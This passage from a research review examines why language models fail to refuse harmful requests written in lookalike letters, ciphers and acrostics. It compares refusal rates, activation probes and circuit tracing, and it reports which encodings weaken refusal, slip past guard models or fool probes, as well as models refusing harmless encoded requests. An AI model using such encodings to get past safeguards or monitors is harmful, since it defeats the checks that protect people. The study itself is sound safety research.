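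The usual measure, refusal of harmful requests, barely distinguishes these models when the requests are in lookalike letters. Their refusal rates ranged over 57 points in plain text but only 8 in lookalike letters. Chance alone would typically produce a range of about 4 points among four identical models, so a range of 8 is just large enough to detect. For harmless requests, the range grew from 15 points in plain text to 69 in lookalike letters. The usual measure can also miss changes in one model over time. During Tülu's later training, its harm gap in lookalike letters grew by 26 points, but its refusal of harmful requests showed no clear change.

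Mistral refuses only 38 harmful requests in plain text and far more when they are encoded, so a test with only harmful requests would make the encoding look like a safety improvement. But its refusals of harmless requests rose even more, from 1 to 63. The gap between its refusals of harmful and harmless requests fell by 9 points, which could be due to chance, but the falls for the other three models are too large for that. Mistral's results also show that blanket refusal of encoded text is not just a side effect of heavy safety training, because Mistral doesn't reliably refuse harmful requests even in plain text.

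### The announcement and the letters

The encoded prompts use different letters from the plain-text ones and also begin with an announcement. To separate the two effects, the researchers also put the announcement before requests in ordinary spelling. The next table shows the harm gap at each step, in points. Its figures come from a separate run, so some differ slightly from those above.

| Model | Plain text | Announcement only | Announcement and lookalike letters | Lost to the announcement | Lost to the letters |
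|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 83 | 16 | −1 | 67 | 17 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 82 | 80 | 55 | 2 | 25 |
| Tülu-3-8B | 80 | 52 | 43 | 28 | 9 |
| Mistral-7B | 36 | 48 | 27 | −12 | 21 |

Telling Llama that a request was encoded, without changing any letters, removed most of the gap between its refusal rates for harmful and harmless requests. With this announcement, it refused 83 of 100 harmless requests in ordinary spelling, compared with 10 without it. These requests needed no decoding, so a failure to recognise harm in encoded text can't explain the increase. Llama may have learned to refuse prompts that mention encodings, or the false claim that ordinary text was encoded may have confused it. The announcement had almost no effect on Qwen, whose gap fell by 25 points because of the changed letters.

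The experiment didn't test lookalike letters without the announcement, so the letters' own effect on Llama is unknown. The announcement had already cut Llama's gap to 16 points, so the letters could hardly reduce it by more than that, even if they would have a large effect alone.

Results from two guard models suggest that the effects of the announcement and the lookalike letters don't simply add up. Zhang and colleagues ran the same comparison on Llama Guard 3 and WildGuard, counting blocked prompts instead of refusals. Llama Guard's gap fell from 75 points in plain text to 63 with the announcement, and to 53 with lookalike letters as well. WildGuard's gap fell from 54 to 36 with the announcement, then recovered to 52 when the letters changed too. The recovery is only just statistically significant. If it is real, the effect of the letters depends on the rest of the prompt, and dividing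 the drop in a model's gap between the announcement and the letters describes that particular prompt better than it describes the encoding.

### Whether the models could read the requests

A harm gap could also shrink because a model reads harmless encoded requests less well and refuses what it can't read. The evidence for lookalike letters is good, and it points against this. When the researchers asked the models to write out the plain text, the models succeeded on roughly 90% of requests or more. Only Tülu read the harmless requests noticeably less well than the harmful ones, and its ten-point difference is too small to account for a 45-point gap.

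Length could also affect the gaps, since the harmful requests averaged 86 characters and the harmless ones 74. But comparing requests of similar length changed the gaps by less than 3 points.

Llama can therefore read lookalike letters when asked, so an inability to decode them probably doesn't explain its 99 refusals of harmless requests. But the decoding test was a separate task. A model that can write out the text on request might not work out its meaning when the prompt only presents it, particularly if the announcement alone can trigger a refusal.

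### A second encoding

Of the seven encodings the researchers tried, only lookalike letters and mathematical bold passed their checks on more than one model. Mathematical bold is a set of Unicode letters in which "bake bread" becomes "𝐛𝐚𝐤𝐞 𝐛𝐫𝐞𝐚𝐝". The table gives refusals per 100 requests, along with the gaps for lookalike letters from the same run.

| Model | Bold letters: harmful | Bold letters: harmless | Bold letters: harm gap | Lookalike letters: harm gap |
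|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 59 | 41 | 18 | 0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 86 | 9 | 77 | 59 |
| Tülu-3-8B | 44 | 6 | 38 | 42 |
| Mistral-7B | 100 | 100 | cannot decode | 25 |

Llama's gap is small in both encodings, but it behaves very differently in each. In bold letters it no longer refused every request, and it let 41 harmful ones through. The complete loss of discrimination in lookalike letters is therefore specific to Llama with that encoding, and encodings in general do not erase the gap. Mistral couldn't read bold letters and refused every request, so its refusals don't show how it treats harm.

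The gap between refusal rates for harmful and harmless requests should be read alongside both rates, because similar gaps can reflect different behaviour. Tülu's gap was about the same in the two encodings. In lookalike letters, the model refused about half of the harmless requests. In bold letters, it refused almost none of them, but its refusal rate for harmful requests fell to 44%, less than half the plain-text rate. Only the bold-letter result looks like a successful jailbreak, and even there, a reply that isn't a refusal may contain nothing harmful. The researchers reported no attack success rates because the judge they had used to measure them flagged 61% to 70% of replies to harmless plain-text requests.

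Guard models can also fail to distinguish harmful from harmless encoded requests by letting nearly all of them through. Zhang and colleagues tested two guards, Llama Guard and WildGuard, and neither blocked more than 2 of 100 harmful requests in any of twelve ciphers, including Base64 and ROT13. The guards probably missed many of these requests because they couldn't decode them, since the language models they are built on couldn't read most of the encodings in the study. When the requests were written in full-width letters ("ｂａｋｅ ｂｒｅａｄ"), Llama Guard blocked 85 harmful ones and WildGuard blocked none.

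### What counts as a refusal

In the four-model experiment, the judge, GPT-5 mini, was instructed to count a reply as a refusal not only if it declined to help, but also if it only repeated the request or was irrelevant to it. As a check, the researchers gave it 1,500 replies containing only encoded text, and it labelled every one a refusal. Two other AI models then labelled a sample of 200 replies. Based on one model's labels, an estimated 63% of the judge's refusals were echoes or irrelevant answers. Based on the other's, the figure was 49%.

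This is a serious problem for studying why models refuse. The researchers partly addressed it by recalculating each gap without the echoed replies and discarding encodings where the gap changed too much. Llama's gap in lookalike letters changed by only 0.2 points. But the recalculation still includes irrelevant answers, so some of Llama's 99 refusals of harmless requests may be confused replies. In that case the loss of discrimination is still real, but "refuses everything" would be too strong a description.

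Discarding encodings that failed the check may also have biased the results. Across 27 combinations of model and encoding, those with larger harm gaps were somewhat more likely to fail, so the remaining encodings may exaggerate how much encoding reduces models' ability to distinguish harmful from harmless requests. The researchers also set their thresholds on the same 200 requests they reported results for. Random variation between runs is less of a concern because repeating the experiment changed the gaps by 1 to 6 points.

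All four models are small, and larger models may respond differently when told that text is encoded. The best evidence on larger models comes from a different kind of test.

### Harmless requests with alarming words

Handa and colleagues tested whether models respond to the meaning of a request or only to its words. They sent their 50 harmless rewrites, which keep the alarming words of the originals, to four models in five ciphers and counted how often their judge wrongly marked the result as unsafe.

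The highest rate was 40%, for gpt-oss-20b with a cipher that replaces each letter with its position on a grid ("bread" becomes b1 c4 e1 a1 d1). This was partly because the model's replies often included a reminder to itself to avoid harmful instructions, which GPT-4o-mini, the judge, wrongly counted as overcaution. On a sample of 50 judgements, GPT-4o-mini's agreement with three human annotators averaged 0.68, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Gemini 1.5 Flash had low rates in most of the ciphers only because it could hardly decode them.

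GPT-4o's results are more informative. Its overcautious errors were most common in the two ciphers it decoded best, reversed words ("ekab daerb") and code words with a key. If it were reacting only to the look of a cipher, it should also have been overcautious with the ones it couldn't read. This suggests that GPT-4o recovered the alarming words and reacted to them, rather than decoding the text without noticing anything harmful. The code-word cipher is weaker evidence than the reversed words, because its key lists the original words in plain text.

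GPT-5 did best, and it also gave no unsafe answers to the harmful versions in these ciphers. Handa and colleagues did not calculate a harm gap, but these results amount to a large one. A model can therefore sometimes tell harmful requests from harmless ones even when they are encoded. However, GPT-5 reasons in writing before it answers, so it may have judged the requests after turning them into plain text. The study also has no plain-text results for the rewritten requests, so we can't tell how much of the other models' overcaution came from the ciphers.

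### What the harm gap reveals about recognition

A large gap between refusal rates for harmful and harmless requests is fairly strong evidence that a model recognises harm. Qwen's gap was 77 points on topic-matched requests written in bold letters, which means that something related to harm was still detectable after encoding and influenced refusal. A general failure to recognise harm is therefore implausible for that model and encoding.

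A gap of zero is much harder to interpret. If Llama failed to recognise harm in lookalike letters, we would expect it to treat harmful and harmless requests alike, as it did, but also to answer both, since neither would seem harmful. Recognition failure could therefore explain the result only in combination with something else, such as a tendency to refuse whatever follows an announcement of encoded text.

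The same habit could hide an intact ability to recognise harm. Suppose a model refuses any request scoring above 4, and that harmful requests score 5 in plain text and harmless ones 2. If the announcement adds 3 points to every score, the scores become 8 and 5. Harmful requests still score 3 points higher, but the model now refuses both kinds. With refusal rates as close to 100% as Llama's, the experiment can't distinguish this model from one that scores both kinds the same.

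The ceiling is less of a problem with bold letters. Llama refused 59 harmful and 41 harmless requests in that encoding, so both rates could have risen or fallen, yet the gap was only 18 points. A uniform increase in the tendency to refuse can't easily explain such a small gap. Either the representation of harm had weakened or refusal had stopped depending on it, but both would produce the same refusal rates.

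Refusing a harmless request also doesn't mean that a model has mistaken it for a harmful one, since Zhao and colleagues found separate directions for harmfulness and refusal. Llama may have refused harmless text without representing it as harmful. Researchers in the four-model experiment tested this with a probe, but withdrew the result after finding that the probe was partly identifying individual requests from its training data.

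## Can harm be detected in a model's activations when the text is encoded?

Refusal rates can't show whether a model represents an encoded request as harmful, so researchers have to measure its activations. The broadest studies of how jailbreaks change activations include very little encoded text.

Ball, Kreuter and Panickssery (2026), in *Understanding Jailbreak Success*, tested 26 kinds of jailbreak on 352 harmful requests, using seven open chat models. They took most of the jailbreaks from Wei and colleagues but left out those that use Base64 or ROT13, without giving a reason. The models had 3 to 14 billion parameters, so they may have been unable to read either encoding.

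The two remaining kinds of altered spelling were leetspeak and vowel removal, which turns "bake bread" into "bk brd". They succeeded on fewer than 20% of requests with Vicuna 13B and on fewer than 12% with each of the other six models. Ball and colleagues left both out of their main analysis because it covers only jailbreaks that worked reasonably often.

For the remaining jailbreaks, Ball and colleagues used the difference of means to compute a harmfulness direction, then measured its similarity to the activations at the end of each request. Successful jailbreaks lowered this similarity in most of the models, but the size of the drop did not predict how often a jailbreak worked.

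Ball and colleagues also tested whether the drop matters. For each jailbreak, they averaged the change it made to the activations and subtracted this "jailbreak vector" while the model processed requests that had previously succeeded. In Vicuna 13B, only 2% of these requests still succeeded. When they removed the harmfulness component from the vectors before subtracting them, 48% succeeded, so much of the vectors' effect in this model came from that component. In MPT 7B, removing the component raised the success rate only from 5% to 7%.

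These results may partly reflect the decision to refuse, because Ball and colleagues measured harmfulness at the end of the instruction, where activations can also reflect that decision. When they averaged over all the tokens of the request, measured harmfulness dropped less in every susceptible model except MPT 7B.

*JailbreakScope*, by He, Wang and colleagues, reached a similar conclusion from seven jailbreaks and five models. Successful jailbreaks moved activations towards the region occupied by harmless requests. The paper classifies jailbreaks by how an attacker produces the prompt, not by whether the text is encoded. It also cites work by Kirch and colleagues, who found that different types of jailbreak produce different patterns in the activations as well as a common shift.

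Encoded requests may not follow the general pattern, because encoding removes the harmful words, while a role-play jailbreak keeps them and adds text around them. Only experiments on encoded text can show how this affects the model's representation of harm.

### Ciphers that a model has learned to read

He, Sel and colleagues (2026), in *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs*, trained probes on the activations of Llama-3.1-8B to detect conversations about biological weapons. They applied the probes, without retraining them, to text in five ciphers that the model could not read. They then fine-tuned the model to read each cipher and applied the same probes again.

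The table gives the AUROC of their main probe. The examples for the grid and the shuffled alphabet use made-up keys.

| Cipher | "bake bread" becomes | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Character codes | 98_97_107_101_32_98_114_101_97_100 | 0.613 | 0.980 |
| Reordered letters | ekab aerbd | 0.620 | 0.988 |
| Grid positions | 12112515001242151114 | 0.615 | 0.971 |
| Swapped neighbours | abek rbaed | 0.642 | 0.989 |
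| Shuffled alphabet | qmtw qhwmz | 0.615 | 0.987 |

The probe scored 0.999 on plain text. He and colleagues report a headline figure of over 98.85%, or 0.9885, for the ciphers. Their main probe exceeded 0.9885 on only one cipher, but its lowest score after fine-tuning was still 0.971.

Before fine-tuning, the model can't read the encoded text, and the probe detects harm in it only slightly better than guessing. A low score is therefore hard to interpret without testing whether the model can decode the text. The probe may do better than guessing because the harmful and harmless conversations differ in something other than meaning, such as length.

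The scores after fine-tuning are evidence against recognition failure. He et al. trained the probe before the model had learned any of the ciphers, and the probe still worked after the model learned them. The model must have represented the decoded conversations much like plain text, at least along the direction the probe measures. If decoding generally bypassed the representation of harm, the probe's score should have stayed near 0.6.

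However, the probe may have detected biology rather than harm. He and colleagues had two biology test sets. One combines harmful biology conversations with ordinary chatbot conversations, and in the other both the harmful and the harmless conversations are about biology. They don't say which set they used for the ciphers, but it was probably the first, easier one, because the plain-text score of 0.999 is well above the probe's average of 0.982 across the two sets.

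The probe's score depends heavily on topic under a stricter version of AUROC, which counts only false-alarm rates between 0.1% and 10% and gives the lowest ones extra weight. On plain text, the probe scored 0.960 on the set with ordinary conversations and 0.683 on the set that was entirely about biology. The cipher results could therefore be much weaker if the harmless requests covered the same topics as the harmful ones.

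It is also unclear when the harm became detectable. The probe that He and colleagues used was designed to monitor a conversation as the model writes its answer. In the cipher experiment, they encoded the user's turns but don't say whether the probe also read the model's answers. If it did, some of the signal may have appeared only after the model had started to answer, which would be late recognition.

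Harmful answers in plain text should have been easy to detect, so the low scores before fine-tuning suggest that the probe's input included none. But the fine-tuned model had also learned to answer in cipher, so its answers could have contributed to the later scores. Reporting the probe's score at the last token of the request would show whether it could detect harm from the request alone.

He and colleagues measured detection, not refusal, so their results can't show whether the fine-tuned model used the signal. The model also learned the ciphers from brief training on encoded conversations and explanations of the rules. A model that learned Base64 from scattered examples in its pre-training data might represent the decoded text differently.

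### Detecting harm or detecting a cipher

A 2025 experiment produced even higher scores, but it included no harmless encoded requests. Youstra, Mahfoud and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Safeguarding LLM Fine-tuning APIs against Cipher Attacks*, fine-tuned copies of Llama-3.1-70B to read seven ciphers. They trained a probe on middle-layer activations at the last token of the input. The probe detected between 96.8% and 100% of harmful requests held out of training, depending on the cipher. For the three ciphers missing from its training data, the rates were 96.8%, 99.3% and 99.5%.

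OpenAI's moderation filter, which checks only the text, detected almost none of the same requests. The activations contained information that the filter missed, but it may not have been about harm. All the harmless requests were in plain text and went to other copies of the model, which had not learned any cipher, so the activations may have differed because of the encoding or the cipher training.

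| | Plain text | Encoded |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful | Tested | Tested |
| Harmless | Tested | Not tested |

The cipher test included no harmless encoded requests, so a probe that flagged every encoded request would have done just as well, as would one that detected some trace of the cipher training in the model. Refusal rates are hard to interpret for the same reason, since measuring a harm gap also requires harmless encoded requests.

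Another of Youstra and colleagues' results is ambiguous for the same reason. A probe trained only on plain text did worse on the ciphers, and adding a single cipher to its training data improved it sharply. They take this as a sign that the probe learned a representation of harm that does not depend on the encoding, but a probe that had only learned to recognise ciphers would also have improved.

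They also looked for further directions by removing the probe's direction from the activations, fitting a new probe to what remained, and repeating this 500 times. Each of the first 100 or so directions separated the two groups almost perfectly, and the scores fell to chance only after about 300. If many of these directions represent harm, a low score on one of them doesn't rule out that the model recognises harm. But the directions could instead distinguish encoded text from plain text.

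Adding one of these directions to the activations did not clearly show that it represents harm. On a sample harmful request in plain text, strongly adding either of the first two directions could make the model answer instead of refuse, but so could strongly subtracting it. If a direction encoded a judgement of harm, adding and subtracting it should have had opposite effects. A better explanation would be that the large change to the activations disrupted refusal.

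Youstra and colleagues also found that small models remain poor at reasoning in a cipher after learning it. Llama-3.1-8B answered 83% of four-option science questions correctly in plain text but only 24% in a shuffled alphabet, about the same as guessing. The 70-billion-parameter version scored 95% and 61%.

The probe in He and colleagues' experiment scored 0.987 on a cipher of the same type with the same 8-billion-parameter model. They fine-tuned the model differently, so it may have learned the cipher better. Alternatively, a model may be able to detect a dangerous topic from a few decoded words, long before it can decode the text well enough to answer questions about it.

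### A near-perfect result that came from repeated requests

*Refusing Everything Looks Safe* measured the harm gap in lookalike letters, using harmless as well as harmful encoded requests and models that could read them. The study computed a harmfulness direction from plain-text activations and used it to score the same requests in lookalike letters. The direction separated harmful from harmless requests almost perfectly in all four models. This looked like strong evidence that models represent the harm in encoded text, even when they refuse harmful and harmless requests alike.

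They later withdrew the result because they had computed the direction from all 200 requests and tested it on encoded versions of the same requests. If a model can decode a request, its activations for the encoded version are close to those for the plain version, so the probe can succeed by matching each encoded request to its original.

A small example shows how this works even when nothing in the activations represents harm. Suppose there are two harmful requests, A and B, and two harmless ones, C and D. Each activation has four coordinates and contains only a marker for the particular request:

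A = (1, 0, 0, 0), B = (0, 1, 0, 0), C = (0, 0, 1, 0), D = (0, 0, 0, 1)

The mean of A and B minus the mean of C and D is (0.5, 0.5, −0.5, −0.5). Along this direction, A and B score 0.5 and C and D score −0.5, so the AUROC is 1. If encoding weakens every marker to 0.8, the encoded versions of A and B score 0.4, those of C and D score −0.4, and the AUROC is still 1. A new request would have its marker in a fifth coordinate, where the direction is 0, so it would score 0 whether or not it was harmful, and the AUROC on new requests would be 0.5.

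Real activations contain much more than a marker for each request. But they also have thousands of coordinates, so a direction fitted to 200 requests can easily pick up features of individual requests.

When the researchers kept the test requests out of the fitting, the AUROC on encoded text fell to between 0.618 and 0.811, depending on the model. With training sets of equal size, including the test requests in the fitting raised the AUROC by between 0.19 and 0.38. In every model, the AUROC on unseen requests was lower for encoded text than for plain text.

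The drop from plain text suggests that encoding weakens the representation of harm, which would support the view that models fail to recognise harm in encoded text, rather than recognising it and not acting on it. The paper considers this explanation but does not claim it, because the sample was only 100 harmful and 100 harmless requests. A direction computed from plain text could also miss harm that the model represents slightly differently when the text is encoded.

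These scores are much lower than He and colleagues' 0.97 to 0.99, possibly for several reasons. He and colleagues trained their model to read the ciphers, but the four models in *Refusing Everything Looks Safe* were not trained to do so. In the four-model experiment, the harmless requests were also matched to the harmful ones by topic, so the probe could not succeed by detecting a dangerous subject. Each encoded prompt also began with an announcement, which strongly affected refusal in some of the models and may have changed the activations too.

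### Length and unreadable encodings

Even a score of 0.618 on unseen requests may overstate how well the probe detected harm. In the four-model experiment, the harmful requests were longer on average, and ranking requests by character count alone gives an AUROC of 0.654, which is higher than the lowest of the four scores on unseen requests.

If two harmful requests have 90 and 80 characters and two harmless ones have 85 and 60, for example, the harmful request is longer in three of the four harmful-harmless pairs, so length alone gives an AUROC of 0.75. Length remains a clue after encoding. Replacing letters with lookalikes makes every request about four times as long in tokens, but a request that was longer in plain text almost always stays longer. When the researchers counted tokens instead of characters, length alone still gave an AUROC of about 0.65.

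The usual significance test, a permutation test, does not catch this problem. It shuffles the labels "harmful" and "harmless" many times and checks whether the real labels give a higher score than the shuffled ones. If length differs between the two groups, the real labels will score higher even if the probe detects only length. The researchers ran this test on a probe trained on plain text, and the probe passed on 14 of 15 encodings.

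The researchers then compared the probe's scores with a stricter baseline, its scores on encodings that the models could not read at all. The probe can't be detecting decoded meaning in those encodings, so it must be detecting length or some other surface feature. They set the threshold at the average of these baseline scores plus two standard deviations.

Suppose three unreadable encodings score 0.62, 0.64 and 0.66. Their average is 0.64 and their standard deviation is 0.02, so the threshold is 0.68. If a readable encoding scores 0.67, that is well above 0.5 but below the threshold, so it gives no evidence that the probe detects meaning. Only two of the 15 encodings passed the researchers' actual threshold.

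This control can't detect a probe that recognises individual requests. In the example with A, B, C and D, an encoding that the model can't read would erase the markers, so all four requests would score 0 and the baseline AUROC would be 0.5. The readable encoding would then pass easily with an AUROC of 1. The problem is worst on the encodings a model reads well, but the baseline comes from the ones it can't read. The only solution is to keep the test requests out of training.

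He and colleagues' scores before fine-tuning serve as a similar baseline, because the model could not yet read the ciphers. They ranged from 0.57 to 0.67 across the four probes tried on the ciphers. The scores after fine-tuning are so much higher that length is unlikely to explain them. The choice of harmless conversations is a more serious weakness, because a model has to decode a cipher to recognise either the topic or the harm.

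### Probes that respond to trigger words

A probe can also miss harm that the model does represent. Harmful requests in plain text often contain alarming words, and a probe can do well by detecting those words rather than the request's purpose. Encoding removes the words from the text, so unless the model rebuilds them internally, such a probe will respond much less, even if the model understands the request.

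Suppose a probe adds 3 points if the text contains an alarming word and 1 point if the model represents the request's aim as harmful. The probe flags any request that scores above 2.

| Request | Alarming word | Harmful aim | Score | Flagged? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain text, harmful | 3 | 1 | 4 | Yes |
| Plain text, harmless but with an alarming word | 3 | 0 | 3 | Yes, wrongly |
| Encoded, harmful | 0 | 1 | 1 | No |
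| Encoded, harmless | 0 | 0 | 0 | No |

The model represents the harmful aim equally strongly in both harmful requests, but the probe flags only the plain-text one. The AUROC on the encoded requests would still be 1, because the harmful one scores higher than the harmless one. Researchers should therefore report AUROC as well as the share of requests flagged at a fixed threshold. With real scores, though, the AUROC would probably fall too, because noise can easily hide a difference of one point.

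He and colleagues found that probes do rely on such words. They wrote 448 clearly harmless prompts containing terms associated with biological weapons, in contexts such as crossword clues and typo corrections. All the probes did worse on these prompts than on the ordinary biology tests. So did a language model they had fine-tuned as a classifier, so the problem is not limited to simple probes.

They tried to reduce it by requiring evidence from several parts of the text. Their main probe averages its scores over windows of 16 tokens, then takes the mean of the eight highest windows. In a simpler version with four windows, a harmless text with one alarming word might score 9, 0, 0 and 0, while a harmful text might score 4 in every window. A probe that uses only the highest window would rank the harmless text as more dangerous. Averaging all four windows gives 2.25 for the harmless text and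 4 for the harmful one, so the harmful text ranks higher.

On the prompts with alarming terms, this method did better than the earlier probe it builds on, by 1.5 percentage points on Llama and 2.7 on Qwen. But most of the probes, including this one, wrongly flagged users who wanted advice on a video game about spreading a disease.

Trigger words make high probe scores on encoded text hard to interpret, as well as low ones. Fang and Marks's model often represented the English word in its middle layers while writing ROT13. If a model similarly reconstructs a trigger word while reading a cipher, a probe that responds only to that word will also respond to the encoded text. This could explain He and colleagues' results. In that case, the probe would show that the model had decoded a trigger word, but not that it had judged the request harmful.

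The choice of harmless requests determines how much a probe can rely on particular words. Ball and colleagues had ChatGPT make each harmful request harmless by changing only the words that made it harmful. This keeps the phrasing and length similar, but the two groups then differ mainly in those words, so a direction computed from the groups may respond largely to vocabulary. A better test would add harmless requests that contain the same alarming words, as Handa and colleagues' rewrites do, and harmful requests that contain no such words.

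### Harm that a probe can read and harm that the model uses

If a probe avoids all these problems and still detects harm in encoded requests that a model answers, that would rule out recognition failure in the weaker sense. The information the probe detects might still not affect whether the model refuses.

Researchers can test this by changing the activations. They would need a model that refuses most harmful requests in plain text but answers many of them when encoded, and that reliably decodes matched harmless requests in the same encoding. They would compute a harmfulness direction from one set of plain-text requests and use a different set for the rest of the experiment. They should also check, with a test such as Zhao and colleagues' reply inversion task, that shifting activations along this direction changes the model's judgement of harm and not only its tendency to refuse.

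The main step is to give each encoded request the harm score of its own plain-text version and leave the rest of its activation unchanged. If x is the activation for the encoded request, u is the harmfulness direction with length 1, and s is the plain-text score, the new activation is:

x + (s − x · u)u

With the direction u = (0.6, 0.8) from the earlier example, an encoded request with the activation (2, 2) scores 2.8. If its plain-text version scores 6.4, the difference is 3.6, and adding 3.6u to the encoded request's activation gives (4.16, 4.88), which scores 6.4. The researchers would make this change at the end of the request and then let the model answer.

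Recognition failure and unused recognition predict different results.

| Measurement or change | Recognition failure | Unused recognition |
|---|---|---|
| Harm score of the encoded request | Close to the score of harmless requests | Close to the score of the plain-text version |
| Set the harm score to the plain-text level | Refusal rises | Refusal barely changes, because the score was already high |
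| Remove the harmfulness direction | Little changes | The model stops calling the request harmful if asked, but refusal barely changes |
| Add the refusal direction | Refusal rises | Refusal rises |

The last row checks that the model can still refuse text in that encoding. The experiment also needs the usual control, a random vector of the same size. If setting the harm score restores refusal no more often than adding the random vector does, the increase in refusals is not specific to harm.

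A model could fail to recognise harm in encoded text and also never have learned to connect harm with refusal there. Its harm score might then be low, and raising the score might still not restore refusal. The results would also be hard to interpret if a model represents harm along many directions, as Youstra and colleagues suggest. Changing the score along one direction might then have too little effect, and the researchers would have to transfer a whole group of directions at once.

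Testing whether the model recognises harm only after it starts answering requires taking the same measurements at each token of the answer. If the harm score is low at the end of the request and rises once the model has written some of the decoded content, raising the score earlier should restore refusal.

The experiment would need more requests than the usual hundred of each kind. In *Refusing Everything Looks Safe*, differences in refusal smaller than about 15 percentage points could be due to chance. Reliably detecting a 10-point difference would take roughly 400 requests per group if the model refuses about half of them, though comparing the same requests with and without the change would reduce that number.

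None of the probe experiments on encoded text included this step. *Refusing Everything Looks Safe* says the most valuable question it leaves open is whether encoding weakens a model's representation of harm or leaves it intact, because the two explanations call for different remedies. A model with a weakened representation needs more or better safety training data, while one with an intact representation needs a better connection between that representation and refusal.

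## What happens inside a model that spells out a harmful word without recognising it?

The closest thing to the missing experiment is a study of a single prompt. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a lightweight model Anthropic released in October 2024, answered a request containing an acrostic. An acrostic hides a word in the initials of a phrase, as "Bears Run East At Dawn" hides "bread". The initials in their prompt spelled the name of a weapon, and the rest of the request asked in ordinary English how to make one.

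Haiku wrote out the word and began to explain, but at the end of its first sentence it stopped and said it could not give detailed instructions. It refused from the first word when the same request was in plain text. The jailbreak therefore worked only in part, and the researchers could examine both the failure and the recovery in one short reply.

### Features and attribution graphs

A probe tests for one property the researcher chose in advance. Circuit tracing instead breaks a model's activity into many small parts and looks for the ones that contributed to its output. Single neurons don't work well as these parts, because one neuron often responds to several unrelated things. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) therefore trained a second network to imitate the part of each layer that processes every position separately. The second network has far more units than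 the original, but only a few are active at once. Many of these units, called features, respond to something a person can name, such as bread or a request for a recipe. The version for Haiku has 30 million features, of which about 235 are active on an average token.

An attribution graph is a map of how the active features produced one particular output token. Each arrow in the graph has a strength:

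influence of feature s on feature t = activation of s × weight from s to t

The influences on a feature add up, and the feature becomes active only if the total passes a threshold. Suppose a feature for "asking how to bake bread" has a threshold of 3. A "bread" feature with activation 4 and weight 0.5 contributes 2, and a "how do I make" feature with activation 3 and weight 0.5 contributes 1.5. Their total of 3.5 passes the threshold, but neither contribution would alone. The two features will often be at different tokens, so attention has to carry information from one token to the other. If it doesn't, the total stays at 2 and the combined feature remains inactive.

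Full graphs are too large to read, so researchers remove the weakest parts and manually group features with similar roles. They then strengthen or suppress some features in the original model and check whether its output changes as the graph predicts. This check is necessary because the second network only approximates the original, with a reconstruction error of 21.7% for Haiku. The graph represents whatever the features miss as "error nodes", which have no interpretation.

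### How the plain-text request leads to refusal

Lindsey and colleagues first traced Haiku's refusal of the plain-text request. The name of the weapon activated features for that weapon and for weapons in general. Those features and the word "make" together activated features specific to making the weapon, which in turn activated more general features for harmful requests and refusal. These led Haiku to output "I", the usual first word of its refusals.

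The step that combines the object with the action matters because many words are harmful only in some requests. For example, Haiku will write an advertisement for cleaning with either of two household products but refuses to write one for cleaning with both together, because the mixture gives off a toxic gas.

The general harmful-request features seem to come from fine-tuning. Lindsey and colleagues found that features for particular kinds of harm are active mostly on ordinary text like that used in pre-training, while the general features are active mostly in chats. They suggest that pre-training supplies many separate concepts of harm and that fine-tuning connects them to refusal. If so, mismatched generalization could mean that an encoded request never activates the particular harm features that fine-tuning connected to refusal.

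### Spelling the word letter by letter

The attribution graph suggests that Haiku had not worked out the word internally before it began its reply with the name of the weapon. Several separate paths each took the first letter of one word in the phrase and promoted outputs with that letter in the right place.

The harmless acrostic shows how this can produce a word. Suppose the model chooses between five whole words, and each path adds one point to every word that has that path's letter in the right position.

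| Possible output | B first | R second | E third | A fourth | D fifth | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BREAD | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| BREAK | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 4 |
| BROAD | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| DREAD | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| BRICK | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |

The result is BREAD, although nothing in the calculation represents bread. The real process is messier, and one group of letter features did not help produce the weapon word at all. Haiku nearly always got the first three letters right but had roughly a 10% chance of getting the ending wrong. Such errors would be surprising if it had represented the whole word from the start, so they fit the graph.

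In other tasks, Haiku can represent a word before writing it. When it wrote a rhyming couplet, features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break before the second line. Suppressing the "rabbit" features changed how that line ended. The acrostic result therefore doesn't reflect a general inability to look ahead.

Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined, and they note that their set of features may lack some of the words. The same could be true of the word the acrostic spells, so not finding a representation of it in the graph is weaker evidence than finding one would be.

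Other encodings may work differently. Fang and Marks's model represented the English word in its middle layers while writing ROT13, but it was encoding its own reasoning, whereas Haiku had to assemble a word that someone else had encoded. The mechanism also varies among acronyms. When a small 18-layer model abbreviated the invented "National Digital Analytics Group", Ameisen and colleagues found that the paths for separate letters did converge, on features that promoted writing "DAG".

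Haiku had no representation of the weapon by the end of the request, so its harm features had little to respond to. Around the start of the assistant's turn, two features linked to harmful requests or refusal were active at only about 2% of their plain-text level, while a third, less specific to refusal, reached 30%. A harmfulness probe at this point would probably have given a low score, but Haiku had not yet decoded the word, so this would not have counted as a failure to recognise harm.

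### An object without a request

Haiku doesn't refuse even after it has written the word and no longer needs to decode anything. Lindsey and colleagues found two features on the written word that might represent harm or refusal, active at about 30% and 10% of their highest levels on the plain-text request. The graphs for the next few tokens showed mostly copying and grammar, with no strong path towards refusal.

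At this point, features for the weapon and for a request for instructions were active, but features specific to making the weapon were not. Lindsey and colleagues attribute this to attention failing to join the object to the request. In the bread example, the model would represent bread and the user's request for instructions, but not yet that the request is for instructions for making bread.

They tested this by activating one of the request-specific features on the written word, at ten times the level it reached later in the reply. This activated the harmful-request features and could make Haiku refuse immediately. They also tried features that respond to the word in more general contexts, at a range of strengths. These raised the chance of an immediate refusal from almost nothing to at most 6%, although they sometimes made Haiku refuse before the end of the sentence.

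Recognition failure predicts this pattern. Activating the missing request-specific feature was enough to trigger refusal, so the connection between the two was intact, while strengthening the signal for the object alone was not enough. However, a tenfold activation is a large change, and the general features only partly substitute for a random control.

The refusal also appeared only when the researchers let the change affect attention. In their other interventions, they often held attention fixed, so each token drew on the same earlier tokens as before. The added feature therefore passed a signal along the paths in the graph and also changed which information the model moved between tokens.

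### From restating the request to refusing it

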